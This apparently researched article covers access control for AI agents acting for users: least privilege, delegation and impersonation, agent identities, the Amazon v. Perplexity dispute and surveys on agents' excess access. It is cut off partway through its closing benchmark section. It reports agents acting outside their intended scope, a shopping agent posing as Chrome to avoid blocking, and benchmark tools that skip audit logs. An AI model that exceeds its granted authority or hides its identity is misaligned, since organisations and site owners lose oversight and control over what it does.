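# Access control for AI agents that act as their users

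## How organisations control access, and where AI agents fit

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or use what. Any organisation with more than a handful of people practises it. For example, warehouse staff cannot open the payroll, and a bank teller can look up a balance but cannot approve a mortgage. The field's rules and habits developed around people and conventional programs, before AI agents arrived. Agents read files, send mail and change records, often through the account of the person they work for. A common complaint is that they receive more access and fewer checks than human accounts do. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of how access control works without AI.

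Amara, a hypothetical accounts clerk, has a work account that lets her read 12,000 documents, send mail to anyone, edit the company's supplier records, and release payments of up to $10,000.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

When Amara logs in, the system checks her password against its records to confirm that she is Amara, which is called authentication. When she opens a purchase order, the system checks its rules to decide whether she may read it, which is called authorization. Authorization depends on authentication, because a rule about what Amara may read can't protect a document if anyone can log in as her.

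*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a picture of access control that still works. Each thing worth protecting has a wall around it, with a door and a guard. The guard has to know who may come in, and visitors need a reliable way to prove who they are, usually by having something that matches what the guard knows. What a visitor presents, such as a password or a cryptographic key, is called a credential.

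Whoever presents the credential is a principal, meaning a person, program or organisation that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder also described the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". This matters for agents because if two parties act through one principal, nobody reading the records afterwards can tell which of them did what.

A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the files in the invoices folder. Authority is everything a principal can read, change or cause by using all of its permissions together, which can include things no administrator ever wrote down. For example, Amara has permission to edit supplier records and permission to release payments. Each looks reasonable for a clerk, but together they give her the authority to put her own bank details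 on a supplier's record and then release that supplier's next payment to herself.

Software often presents a token where a person would type a password. A token is a digital credential, usually short-lived, that records whom it concerns and what it permits. Its scope is the label that names the kinds of operation it permits. If Amara connects a scheduling app to her work account, the app might receive a token with the scope "read calendar", and the mail server will reject that token. Other software has its own account, called a service account, which belongs to no person. The program that backs up the company's files each night typically uses a service account because it has to read nearly everything when nobody is logged in.

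### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder did not think anyone knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The best known is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. A second reason, quoted less often, is that fewer programs then hold each privilege, so investigators have fewer to examine when someone misuses it.

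Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object, with no exceptions for start-up, recovery or maintenance. It has two awkward consequences. The system needs a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. And designers should distrust any shortcut in which the system remembers an earlier "yes" to save time. Suppose Amara opens a folder at nine and the company suspends her at noon. A system that relies on the nine o'clock answer will go on serving her files all afternoon. (Cutting someone off in the middle of a job has its own costs, as Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged.)

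They also advised starting with no access and adding permissions one by one, because people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly refused than when it is wrongly allowed. A clerk who cannot open a file she needs will soon complain, but if she can open 500 files she doesn't need, her work carries on as normal and the error may never be discovered.

Saltzer and Schroeder described all eight principles as warnings. A design that breaks one deserves a closer look, which may show that the violation is harmless. So an agent having more access than it needs doesn't by itself prove that its design is flawed.

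### The life of a human account

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. A large part of it covers how an organisation should run its accounts. These rules are easiest to understand by following one person's career.

When Amara joins, someone requests an account for her and an authorised person approves the request. The company records her groups, her roles and the privileges that come with them. If she moves to another department, the company must tell whoever manages the accounts within a set time, so that they can update her access. When she leaves, the company disables her account. It should also disable accounts that have expired or that nobody has used for a set period. In regular access reviews, someone checks whether each privilege still has a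 purpose and removes those that don't. The catalogue leaves the intervals blank for each organisation to fill in, so a company that reviews accounts every month and one that reviews them every year can both follow it.

Other rules limit what one person can do alone. For example, the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. NIST calls this separation of duties, and it is meant to prevent anyone from abusing the system without an accomplice. For especially sensitive actions, an organisation can go further and require approval from two authorised people, although NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of this where public safety depends on an immediate response. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes the same idea. Their example is a bank's safe-deposit box, which no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open when two people hold its two keys.

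At Amara's company, she may release only payments that a colleague has requested. That rule stops her from inventing a payment, but it doesn't prevent the trick with the bank details, where the colleague's request is genuine and only the destination is false. A stricter company would assign supplier records and payments to different clerks. NIST notes that conflicts between duties like these can span several systems, so checking each system separately will miss them.

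The catalogue is written mainly for human users, and it ties account management to the personnel office's procedures for transfers and departures. But it applies least privilege to both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that on a plain reading covers agents. NIST is also writing overlays for AI, which are versions of the catalogue adapted to particular kinds of system. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned subjects.

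### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its own actions. A language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in response to text. Published definitions of agents differ mainly in emphasis. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, defines agents as systems that act on decisions the model makes while it is running. This definition excludes chatbots that only write replies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, puts more weight on complex goals and limited human supervision.

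A program surrounding the model sends it the user's instruction and a list of tools, each a function such as "search documents" or "send mail". The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs it needs. The program runs the tool, so the model doesn't access files directly. The program then returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

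A conventional program could do much of the same work. A programmer might write a script that opens each file in the invoices folder, reads the order number from a fixed place on the page, fetches the purchase order with that number and compares the totals. The script may treat invoices differently, but every branch is in the code, so an administrator can work out which permissions it will need before it first runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes agents from conventional systems, in which the code fixes which component calls which. An agent chooses its sequence of calls as it runs, based on a mixture of instructions and whatever it has just read.

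An agent that receives an invoice with no order number might search the supplier's old mail for the number, open the supplier's contract, or send a blurred scan to an outside service that reads images. All these routes can lead to the same correct answer, but they use different permissions, and sending the scan also discloses a company document to a third party. Zhou and Zhang conclude that finishing the task successfully does not show that an agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

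Agents also receive looser instructions than conventional software does. Conventional software mostly receives button clicks and completed forms, which South describes as a clear, auditable record of what the user intended. An agent may receive a forwarded email thread with a line at the top asking it to deal with this. It then has to work out what the user wants and how much she meant to authorise. Booth and colleagues' questions for public comment include the resulting problem of how an organisation can apply least privilege to an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict at deployment.

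South argues that an agent is just another client application to a mail server or a database, and that the established practice for authenticating and authorising such applications carries over. The server needs proof of which software is making the request and, where the software acts for someone, proof of who that person is and what they agreed to.

### Sixty documents and one message

Amara has to match 30 invoices with 30 purchase orders. She asks an agent to do this and mail a summary to her manager, Ben. The agent needs to read 60 documents, 0.5% of the 12,000 that Amara can read, and send one message to Ben. It does not need to edit a supplier record or release a payment.

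A grant is the part of Amara's authority that she gives the agent, together with any conditions on it. The loosest grant would cover everything in her account. The tightest useful one would cover only those 60 documents and that one message, and would end once the message was sent.

The figure of 60 assumes the task goes smoothly. One missing order number could send the agent to a delivery note or an old email that nobody would have thought to list beforehand. As Zhou and Zhang say, a workable grant has to leave some room for looking around while still limiting what can follow from it. The practical question is how much room to leave. Counting documents can also mislead, because the count doesn't show how much harm each permission could do. The task leaves 11,940 of Amara's documents unused, but the most dangerous thing it leaves unused may be her permission to release payments, which is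 a single entry in the list.

### Three claims in one

The complaint that agents get more access and fewer checks than human accounts contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One reading of the claim is that agents get more access than their task needs. That is true of Amara's agent if it can open 12,000 documents in order to read 60. It would be equally true of Amara if she did the matching by hand. Organisations fit a person's access to her post, which covers many tasks over many months, and few people object to that. Evidence that an agent's access exceeds its task therefore doesn't show, by itself, that organisations are more generous to agents than to people. It needs a further argument, perhaps that access for a single task can and should be narrower than access for a whole job, or that spare permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them.

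Giving an agent more access than its user has is a separate problem. If the agent works through a service account that can read the whole finance archive, including salaries that Amara's own account cannot open, she could find out what a colleague earns by asking the agent. A control in NIST's catalogue stops designated software from running with higher privileges than the people who run it, because those people may otherwise indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. An agent that can use only Amara's own permissions does not have this problem, even if those permissions far exceed what the task needs.

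The claim that agents face fewer checks than human accounts doesn't depend on how much access they have. The relevant checks are approval at the start, changes on transfer, closure at the end, periodic reviews and rules that require a second person. An agent confined to 60 documents might have no owner, no end date and no reviewer, while one with sweeping access might go through every check that Amara's account does. It is fairer to compare agents with how an organisation actually manages its staff accounts than with what NIST's catalogue says it should do, because a company that neglects its agents may neglect its human accounts just as badly. The comparison is hardest when an agent works inside Amara's own account, since there is then only one account to check and the agent's actions appear in other systems as Amara's.

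## Impersonation and delegation

When Amara's agent mails its summary to Ben, the mail system has to record a sender. Recording only Amara is called impersonation, while recording that an agent sent the message on her behalf is called delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both terms.

Under impersonation, software receives all the rights that a user has "within some defined rights context", and within that context the receiving system cannot tell the software from the user. Other parts of the company's identity system may be able to tell them apart, but this isn't required. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is using some of the user's rights to represent her. Jones and colleagues add that a principal can also act purely on its own behalf, which is neither impersonation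 nor delegation. The program that backs up the company's files each night does this.

### Who is visible, and how much is permitted

Impersonation and delegation differ mostly in who is visible. Their definitions leave open how much the software may do, so impersonation isn't necessarily the more dangerous arrangement. Jones and colleagues say that the ability to impersonate someone can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. For example, Amara's company could give the agent a token that names only Amara, permits one message to Ben and expires in ten minutes. The mail system would record that Amara wrote to Ben, so this is impersonation, but the agent could do almost nothing else with the token.

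The company could also register the agent under its own name and let it use every permission Amara has. This is delegation. The logs would show both names, but the agent could still release a $10,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

Making the agent visible is still useful because it keeps the records clear and lets the company write rules for the agent alone, such as a rule that it may only email colleagues. Somebody has to write those rules, though, whereas a limit on permissions reduces the harm an agent can do even if nobody knows it is there. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation urges organisations to replace impersonation with delegation, in which agents prove how much the user has delegated to them and remain distinguishable from her. A company can limit an agent's permissions without making it distinguishable from the user, and vice versa.

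### What the mail system sees

The simplest way to connect an agent is to let it use Amara's own login. She might type her password into the agent's settings, or run the agent in a browser where she has already logged in. After a login, a website typically gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the user doesn't have to retype her password. Software that controls the browser can use the cookie too. Either way, if the agent sends a message to Ben, the mail system logs Amara as the sender. Sharing the session is somewhat safer than sharing the password, because the session ends when she logs out, while the password works until she changes it.

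A company might instead run one agent for the whole finance team through a shared service account. The log then lists "finance-automation" as the sender of the message to Ben and doesn't mention Amara. If ten clerks use the agent, the mail system can't show which of them asked for the message. The account also needs enough permissions for all ten clerks' work, which creates the salary-file problem described earlier. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, but reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

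A workload identity is a credential that identifies a running piece of software, called a workload, rather than the user it works for. The surrounding computer system issues it automatically. SPIFFE is a widely known standard for workload identities. A companion program, SPIRE, uses information about the company's machines to confirm what a piece of software is, then gives it a short-lived, cryptographically signed identity document. Nobody has to store a password in the agent's settings, where a thief might find it. The mail log would include the name of the invoice-matching program, but it wouldn't show that the program was working for Amara unless the company added her name by some other means.

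South points out two further limits. SPIRE can verify software only on machines that the company controls, so an outside supplier has no particular reason to trust the result. Knowing which program is running is also less informative for an agent than for conventional software, because the program may keep its name but behave differently if the company switches the agent to another language model. South therefore wants an agent's identity to include details of the model, its version and its capabilities.

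The remaining arrangement is a dedicated agent identity, with its own entry in the company's directory and a named owner. When the agent works for Amara, its credential can include both their names, so the mail log can show that the invoice agent sent a message to Ben on Amara's behalf. By October 2025, South could list products of this kind from Microsoft and Okta, two large suppliers of identity software, although different suppliers' systems did not work together well.

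A dedicated identity only helps if the receiving system checks it, and an older mail system may have room for only one name. South suggests placing a gateway in front of such systems to check the agent's detailed credential and swap it for the simple key the old system expects. This is a sensible compromise, but only the gateway's log then contains both the user's and the agent's names. Someone investigating a strange email in the mail system's own records will see the simple key's account, and will have to know that the gateway exists to find both names.

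### Should agents have identities of their own?

South describes four models that a standard for agent identity might need to support:

- The enhanced service account treats the agent as another piece of company software and adds details such as its model and version to its credential. South considers this the most likely arrangement for businesses in the near term.
- The delegated user sub-identity is an identity derived from a particular user's session. The agent has a name of its own but depends on that user for its authority.
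- Federated trust lets organisations recognise one another's agents without one central authority that issues every identity.
- The sovereign and portable identity gives each running agent a globally unique identifier and cryptographic keys of its own, so that it can prove who it is directly to whomever it deals with.

These four options address two different questions. The service account and the sub-identity differ in whose authority the agent uses. Federation and portable identities let an outside party check an agent's identity, and either could carry a sub-identity across company boundaries. For Amara's task, the sub-identity looks like the best fit, because the job begins with her request and should never exceed her permissions. If the same agent also checks for overdue invoices every night without a clerk asking it to, a service account suits that part of the work better. South notes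 that agents can alternate between the two roles, so a company may need to give one agent two kinds of identity and track which one it is using.

The best practical reason to give agents their own identities is that the company can then control the agent's access separately from the user's. If the invoice agent starts mailing people it shouldn't, an administrator can disable its identity while Amara keeps working. If the agent worked through Amara's login, the company would have to lock Amara out to stop it. The company can also permanently remove an agent's identity when it retires the agent, which South regards as an essential last step.

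Giving agents their own identities also has drawbacks. Each identity is another account that someone must own, review and close. It can also be given its own permissions, and an administrator in a hurry may grant the agent some that none of its users have. Nor does having an identity guarantee that anyone is accountable for the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, relied on a method that let software register automatically with a server. South calls this a critical security flaw where registration is open to all, because it produces large numbers of identities with no link to a real developer or organisation.

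A more basic objection to separate identities is that an agent may just be a tool. Nobody gives a spell-checker its own account, and the user remains responsible for what she sends. On this view, "Amara sent it" is true, and a separate identity wrongly suggests a second actor. This argument works well for a tool that does one predictable thing, but less well for an agent that chose the recipient, the attachment and the wording while Amara was at lunch, because the company has good reason to want to know which choices were hers. Leaving cost aside, the case for separate identities seems strong inside a company, because one organisation runs the agent, the mail system and the accounts, and it gains from telling agent and user apart. On the open web, the organisation that learns an agent's identity may use it to turn the agent away.

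### The agent inside the browser

The Assistant, an optional agent in the AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, is a test case for the tool argument. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) describes how it shops. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

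Companies place most of their limits on software in application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of requests that services accept from other programs. If Amara's agent used the mail system's API with a token for reading mail, it couldn't send any. But if the agent can click, it can send mail with the Send button on the webmail page in her browser. South says that such agents bypass all the traditional controls built into APIs.

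The site's checks on Amara still apply, so an agent in her browser can't release a payment of more than $10,000 or open a file that she can't open. Her company could also have her run the agent in a separate account with fewer permissions, or restrict which sites the browser will open. Without these precautions, a browser agent is close to the broadest form of impersonation, in which the site treats the agent as the user and lets it do everything she may do.

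The term "impersonation" applies only if there is a second party. Amazon and Perplexity have spent a year in court over whether Perplexity's Assistant is the user's tool or Perplexity's agent. If it is only a tool, the user is acting for herself, and the arrangement is neither impersonation nor delegation in Jones and colleagues' terms. If it is Perplexity's agent, Perplexity is using her account.

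### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, called on Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

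Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also lets companies sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

Amazon's best argument is that a customer can't give away permission that belongs to the store. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, and its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), argues that trespassing with code is no more lawful than trespassing with a lockpick. Amazon also had a useful precedent from 2016, when the same appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have promotional messages sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share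 the promotion. Amazon added that the Assistant differs from an ordinary browser because it navigates the store by itself, on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Perplexity answered that its servers never contact Amazon's, because the user's browser does so from the user's computer, with the user's login. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's site. According to the trade publication CX Dive, Perplexity also publicly accused Amazon of rejecting people's right to have an assistant or employee act for them. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned in its appeal brief that platforms could use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install. Amazon does have a competing interest, as it launched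 its own AI agents in 2025.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's account of the ruling, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the site's terms controlled. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and she held at that stage that an agent needed both.

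The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Smith, writing for the three judges, decided the case on the word "access". The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence before them, the judges thought the user had entered the computers with the Assistant's help. They were also wary of Amazon's reading because it might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

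Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade them either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but Smith considered this a rather abstract injury because customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

This was a narrow win for Perplexity. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't have to decide whether it would have needed Amazon's authorization. They left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would count as accessing Amazon's computers. They also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, praised the ruling as legally and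 technically correct.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new approach as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

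*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that by 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended claims and allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. That decision lets Amazon try to prove its claims but doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

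### Whose permission is needed?

The question hardly comes up for Amara's invoices, because her employer owns the mail system and the documents and can set the rules for both her and her agent. On someone else's website, a browser agent can work with only the user's permission, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling suggests that this permission may also be enough to protect the agent's maker from liability under the federal hacking law. The site may still forbid agents in its contract with the user.

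Constantin reports that in September 2026, people who sent Meta's AI assistant, Muse, to shop on Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This puts the customer in an awkward position, because she made the agreement. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That would make a password harder to steal through the agent, but the agent could still do whatever the password allows.

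Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for a business that takes orders on its own platform, but weaker for software on a shopper's own computer, which is more like a friend who goes to the restaurant for her. Currently, an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, while one that passes for Chrome may get in. Agents are unlikely to identify themselves honestly unless they benefit from doing so.

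### How banks dealt with the same problem

Banks faced a similar problem with budgeting apps. Early apps asked customers for their online banking passwords, logged in as them and copied the balances off the page, a practice called screen scraping. To the bank, the app looked like the customer. The app only needed to read transactions, but the password might also let it make payments. A customer who wanted to drop one app had to change her password, which also cut off her other apps.

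With token-based access, the app sends the customer to her bank's own website, where she logs in and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then gives the app a token that only lets it read those accounts. The app never receives her password. The bank knows which app is making each request, and the customer can cancel that app's access without affecting other apps.

The European Union settled by law whose permission the app needed. Its second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, gives authorised payment and account-information firms a right to access a customer's account with the customer's consent, whether or not they have a contract with the bank. The firms must identify themselves to the bank, which may refuse them access for objectively justified reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. Because a bank can't refuse a firm merely for identifying itself, firms lose most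 of the reason to hide who they are. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on access to customers' data in October 2024, banks challenged it in court, and the bureau reopened it the following year.

AI agents are a harder case. Budgeting apps mostly need the same few things, so a bank can build an API that supplies them. A shopping agent may need any page on a shop's site, and it is difficult to write a scope for a request like "find me a decent kettle". European regulators also authorise the firms that connect to banks, but shops have no comparable list of approved agents.

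### Signed identification for web agents

A user-agent string doesn't prove which program sent a request, because any program can identify itself as Chrome. South argues that the open web will be locked down unless websites have a reliable way to authenticate agents. One approach, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures.

The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires. The request also includes the address of the public key, which the site fetches to check the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever made the request had access to the operator's private key. Because the signature covers the site's name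 and expires soon, someone who copies it can't use it on another site or much later.

A valid signature is much better evidence of who operates an agent than a user-agent string is. It doesn't show that the operator is honest, since anyone can buy a web address and publish a key there. It also doesn't show that the customer asked for the purchase, or that the agent understood her. Visitors without signatures aren't necessarily human, because an operator that wants to hide won't sign its requests.

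Signing is also awkward for agents that run on people's computers. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it and sign whatever they liked. The operator could give each copy its own key, or sign requests on its servers, though the servers would then have to trust what the user's copy sent them.

When a signed agent works inside a customer's logged-in session, the site can identify the operator from the signature and the customer from the session. This gives the site the same visibility as delegation but doesn't limit what the agent may do. The site has to set that limit itself, perhaps by letting the agent fill a basket but requiring the customer to press the payment button.

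## Whether agents hold more access and face fewer checks than people

Each part of the complaint needs different evidence. To show that agents get more access than their tasks need, a researcher would compare the permissions each agent holds with those its tasks use. To show that agents get more access than people, she would compare each agent's permissions with those of its user, or of an employee who does the same job. To test whether agents face fewer checks, she would compare the checks on agents' accounts with those on staff accounts at the same company.

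Very little published evidence fits these descriptions. Most of the figures come from surveys of security staff, and companies that sell security products paid for most of those surveys. The surveys, along with measurements of human accounts and some experiments, provide good evidence that agents get more access than their tasks need. The evidence that agents get more access than people is weak, and the claim that they face fewer checks is largely untested.

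### What security staff say about agents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, 21% strongly and 53% somewhat (Baron, 2026).

The survey also covered the arrangements described in the previous section. It found that 31% of organisations let agents run under a human user's identity, 43% used shared service accounts, 36% gave agents dedicated identities and 52% used workload identities. The total exceeds 100% because many organisations use several arrangements. These are shares of organisations, so they don't show how many agents work in each way. A company with one agent in a clerk's account and 500 agents with their own identities would count equally towards the 31% and the 36%.

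Aembit, which sells access management for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers may still be right, but respondents were given the statement that agents often get too much access, and agreeing "somewhat" with it takes little conviction. Baron reports that 18% of respondents' organisations used no agents, so some of the opinions may not come from experience.

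The survey's most misquoted number is 68%, the share of organisations that could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. It includes every organisation that gave an answer short of "very clearly". The report's summary and the headline of the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leave out the word "very". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* also changes the organisations to workers.

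In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, although only 25% agreed strongly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% said they could trace an agent's actions but couldn't very clearly tell them from a person's. Both can be true, because an investigator may be able to match a mail log that names only Amara with the agent's own log.

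### Confident organisations, broad access

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for its August 2026 report, *Agents Without Guardrails*. All worked at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the report for Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents.

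TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope (its job, not the label in a token) or authorised access. This combines 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gave the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would reduce it to 19% of the whole sample. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations in a separate CSA survey, commissioned by Zenity, another security company, had seen agents exceed their intended permissions.

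These figures show that agents misbehave at many organisations, but they are a poor measure of excess access. An agent with exactly the permissions it needs can still misuse them, for example by emailing Amara's summary to the wrong Ben. Counting organisations also hides how often agents misbehave, because a company with one slip in 100,000 tasks counts the same as a company with a slip every day.

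EMA's questions about how organisations grant access are more useful. Only 33% of respondents said new agents receive just the access their task requires, while 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Standing access is permission that stays in force when no task is using it. Cequence says in its press release that all the other organisations rely on broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never. Yet 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.

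In the CSA's survey, 74% of respondents thought agents often get too much access, while 94% of EMA's respondents were confident that their own agents don't. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the CSA's respondents judged a statement about agents in general, whereas EMA's judged their own agents, for which many of them were responsible. The 33% figure deserves more weight than either opinion because it describes what organisations do, although it is also self-reported.

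### How much of their access people use

The claim that 96% of employees do not fully use their access almost certainly comes from research by Oso, which sells permission controls for agents, and the security company Cyera. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), the research covered 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) presents it as the first empirical study of how employees use their permissions. The average worker held 1,500 permissions and used about 60 (4%). Nearly a third of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

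The 96% figure is a share of permissions. An opinion article in SC Media turned it into a share of people, stating without a source that 96% of employees do not fully use their access. The two shares can be very different. If everyone at a company used 99 of their 100 permissions, 100% of employees would have some unused access, but only 1% of permissions would be unused.

Unused permissions aren't necessarily unneeded either. Amara may need last year's tax files every January and a colleague's folders when he is on holiday, and a 90-day study could miss both. Dormant accounts also lower the average. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that users who took some action used 17% of their permissions, which is still low but four times the headline figure. Much of the unused access therefore probably belongs to people who did nothing in those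 applications for three months. Oso infers that workers have ten times the access they need from the finding that they touched only 9% of sensitive data, but this assumes that all unused access is unnecessary.

In earlier measurements of other systems, much of the granted access also went unused. Microsoft (2021) assessed more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities in their cloud systems used less than 5% of their permissions. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance puts unused privileges at 85%. The percentage depends heavily on what researchers count as a permission.

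In a survey of more than 700 US employees, 48% said they had access to more company data than their jobs required, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of employees have access to more data than they need* (2019). In an older survey by the Ponemon Institute for Varonis, a data-security company, 62% of end users said they could see company data that they probably shouldn't, according to eSecurity Planet's *Employees Have Access to Data They Shouldn't Be Able to See*. The CSA's higher figure of 74% for agents doesn't show that excess access is more common among agents, because the employees were describing their own access, while the security professionals were judging a general statement about agents.

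Conventional software has the same problem. GitHub workflows are scripts that automatically test or publish code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 such workflows had more privileges than they needed.

This history makes it harder to argue that organisations are unusually generous with agents' access, because they were already generous with everyone and everything else. But it strengthens the claim that agents have more access than their tasks need. In the CSA's survey, 23% of respondents said that an agent's access typically follows the permissions of the person making the request. Such an agent receives even the permissions its user never uses. If workers use 4% of their permissions in three months of varied work, an agent doing one of their tasks should usually need even fewer.

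Organisations also have a reason to hold agents to a stricter standard than people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations gave people access by role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out suitable permissions when someone assigns it. If that works reliably, Amara's company has a poor defence in saying that her agent has the same access she does, because it could have narrowed the agent's access with little effort.

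### Excess access in agents themselves

The best evidence would be a study like Oso's for agents. The closest large measurement covers the add-ons that agents use. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills for actions beyond what the user's task requires. Skills are packages of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent to do a particular kind of work. A first pass flagged 8,328 skills, and further validation confirmed the problem in 6,590. About 45% of those collected more data than they needed.

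The paper calls the problem widespread, which is fair if that means it affects thousands of published skills. But the 6,590 skills are just under 10% of the total, and the detector confirmed no excess in the rest. The result also concerns what skill authors wrote, and companies may give the agents that run these skills much more or much less access.

People can also give agents too much access directly. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's long-standing habit of granting excessive permissions continues with agents, although they became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

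### Whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need

Spare permissions would matter less if agents did not use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three use more authority than the task needs. For example, one task is to record that an employee has a new manager. An ordinary tool submits the change through the personnel system, which notifies people and logs the change. A high-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database, skipping the notifications and the log.

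Using a powerful tool would be sensible if the ordinary ones couldn't do the job. To rule out that possibility, Yang and colleagues had two language models judge whether every tool was sufficient, then had human experts audit the tasks.

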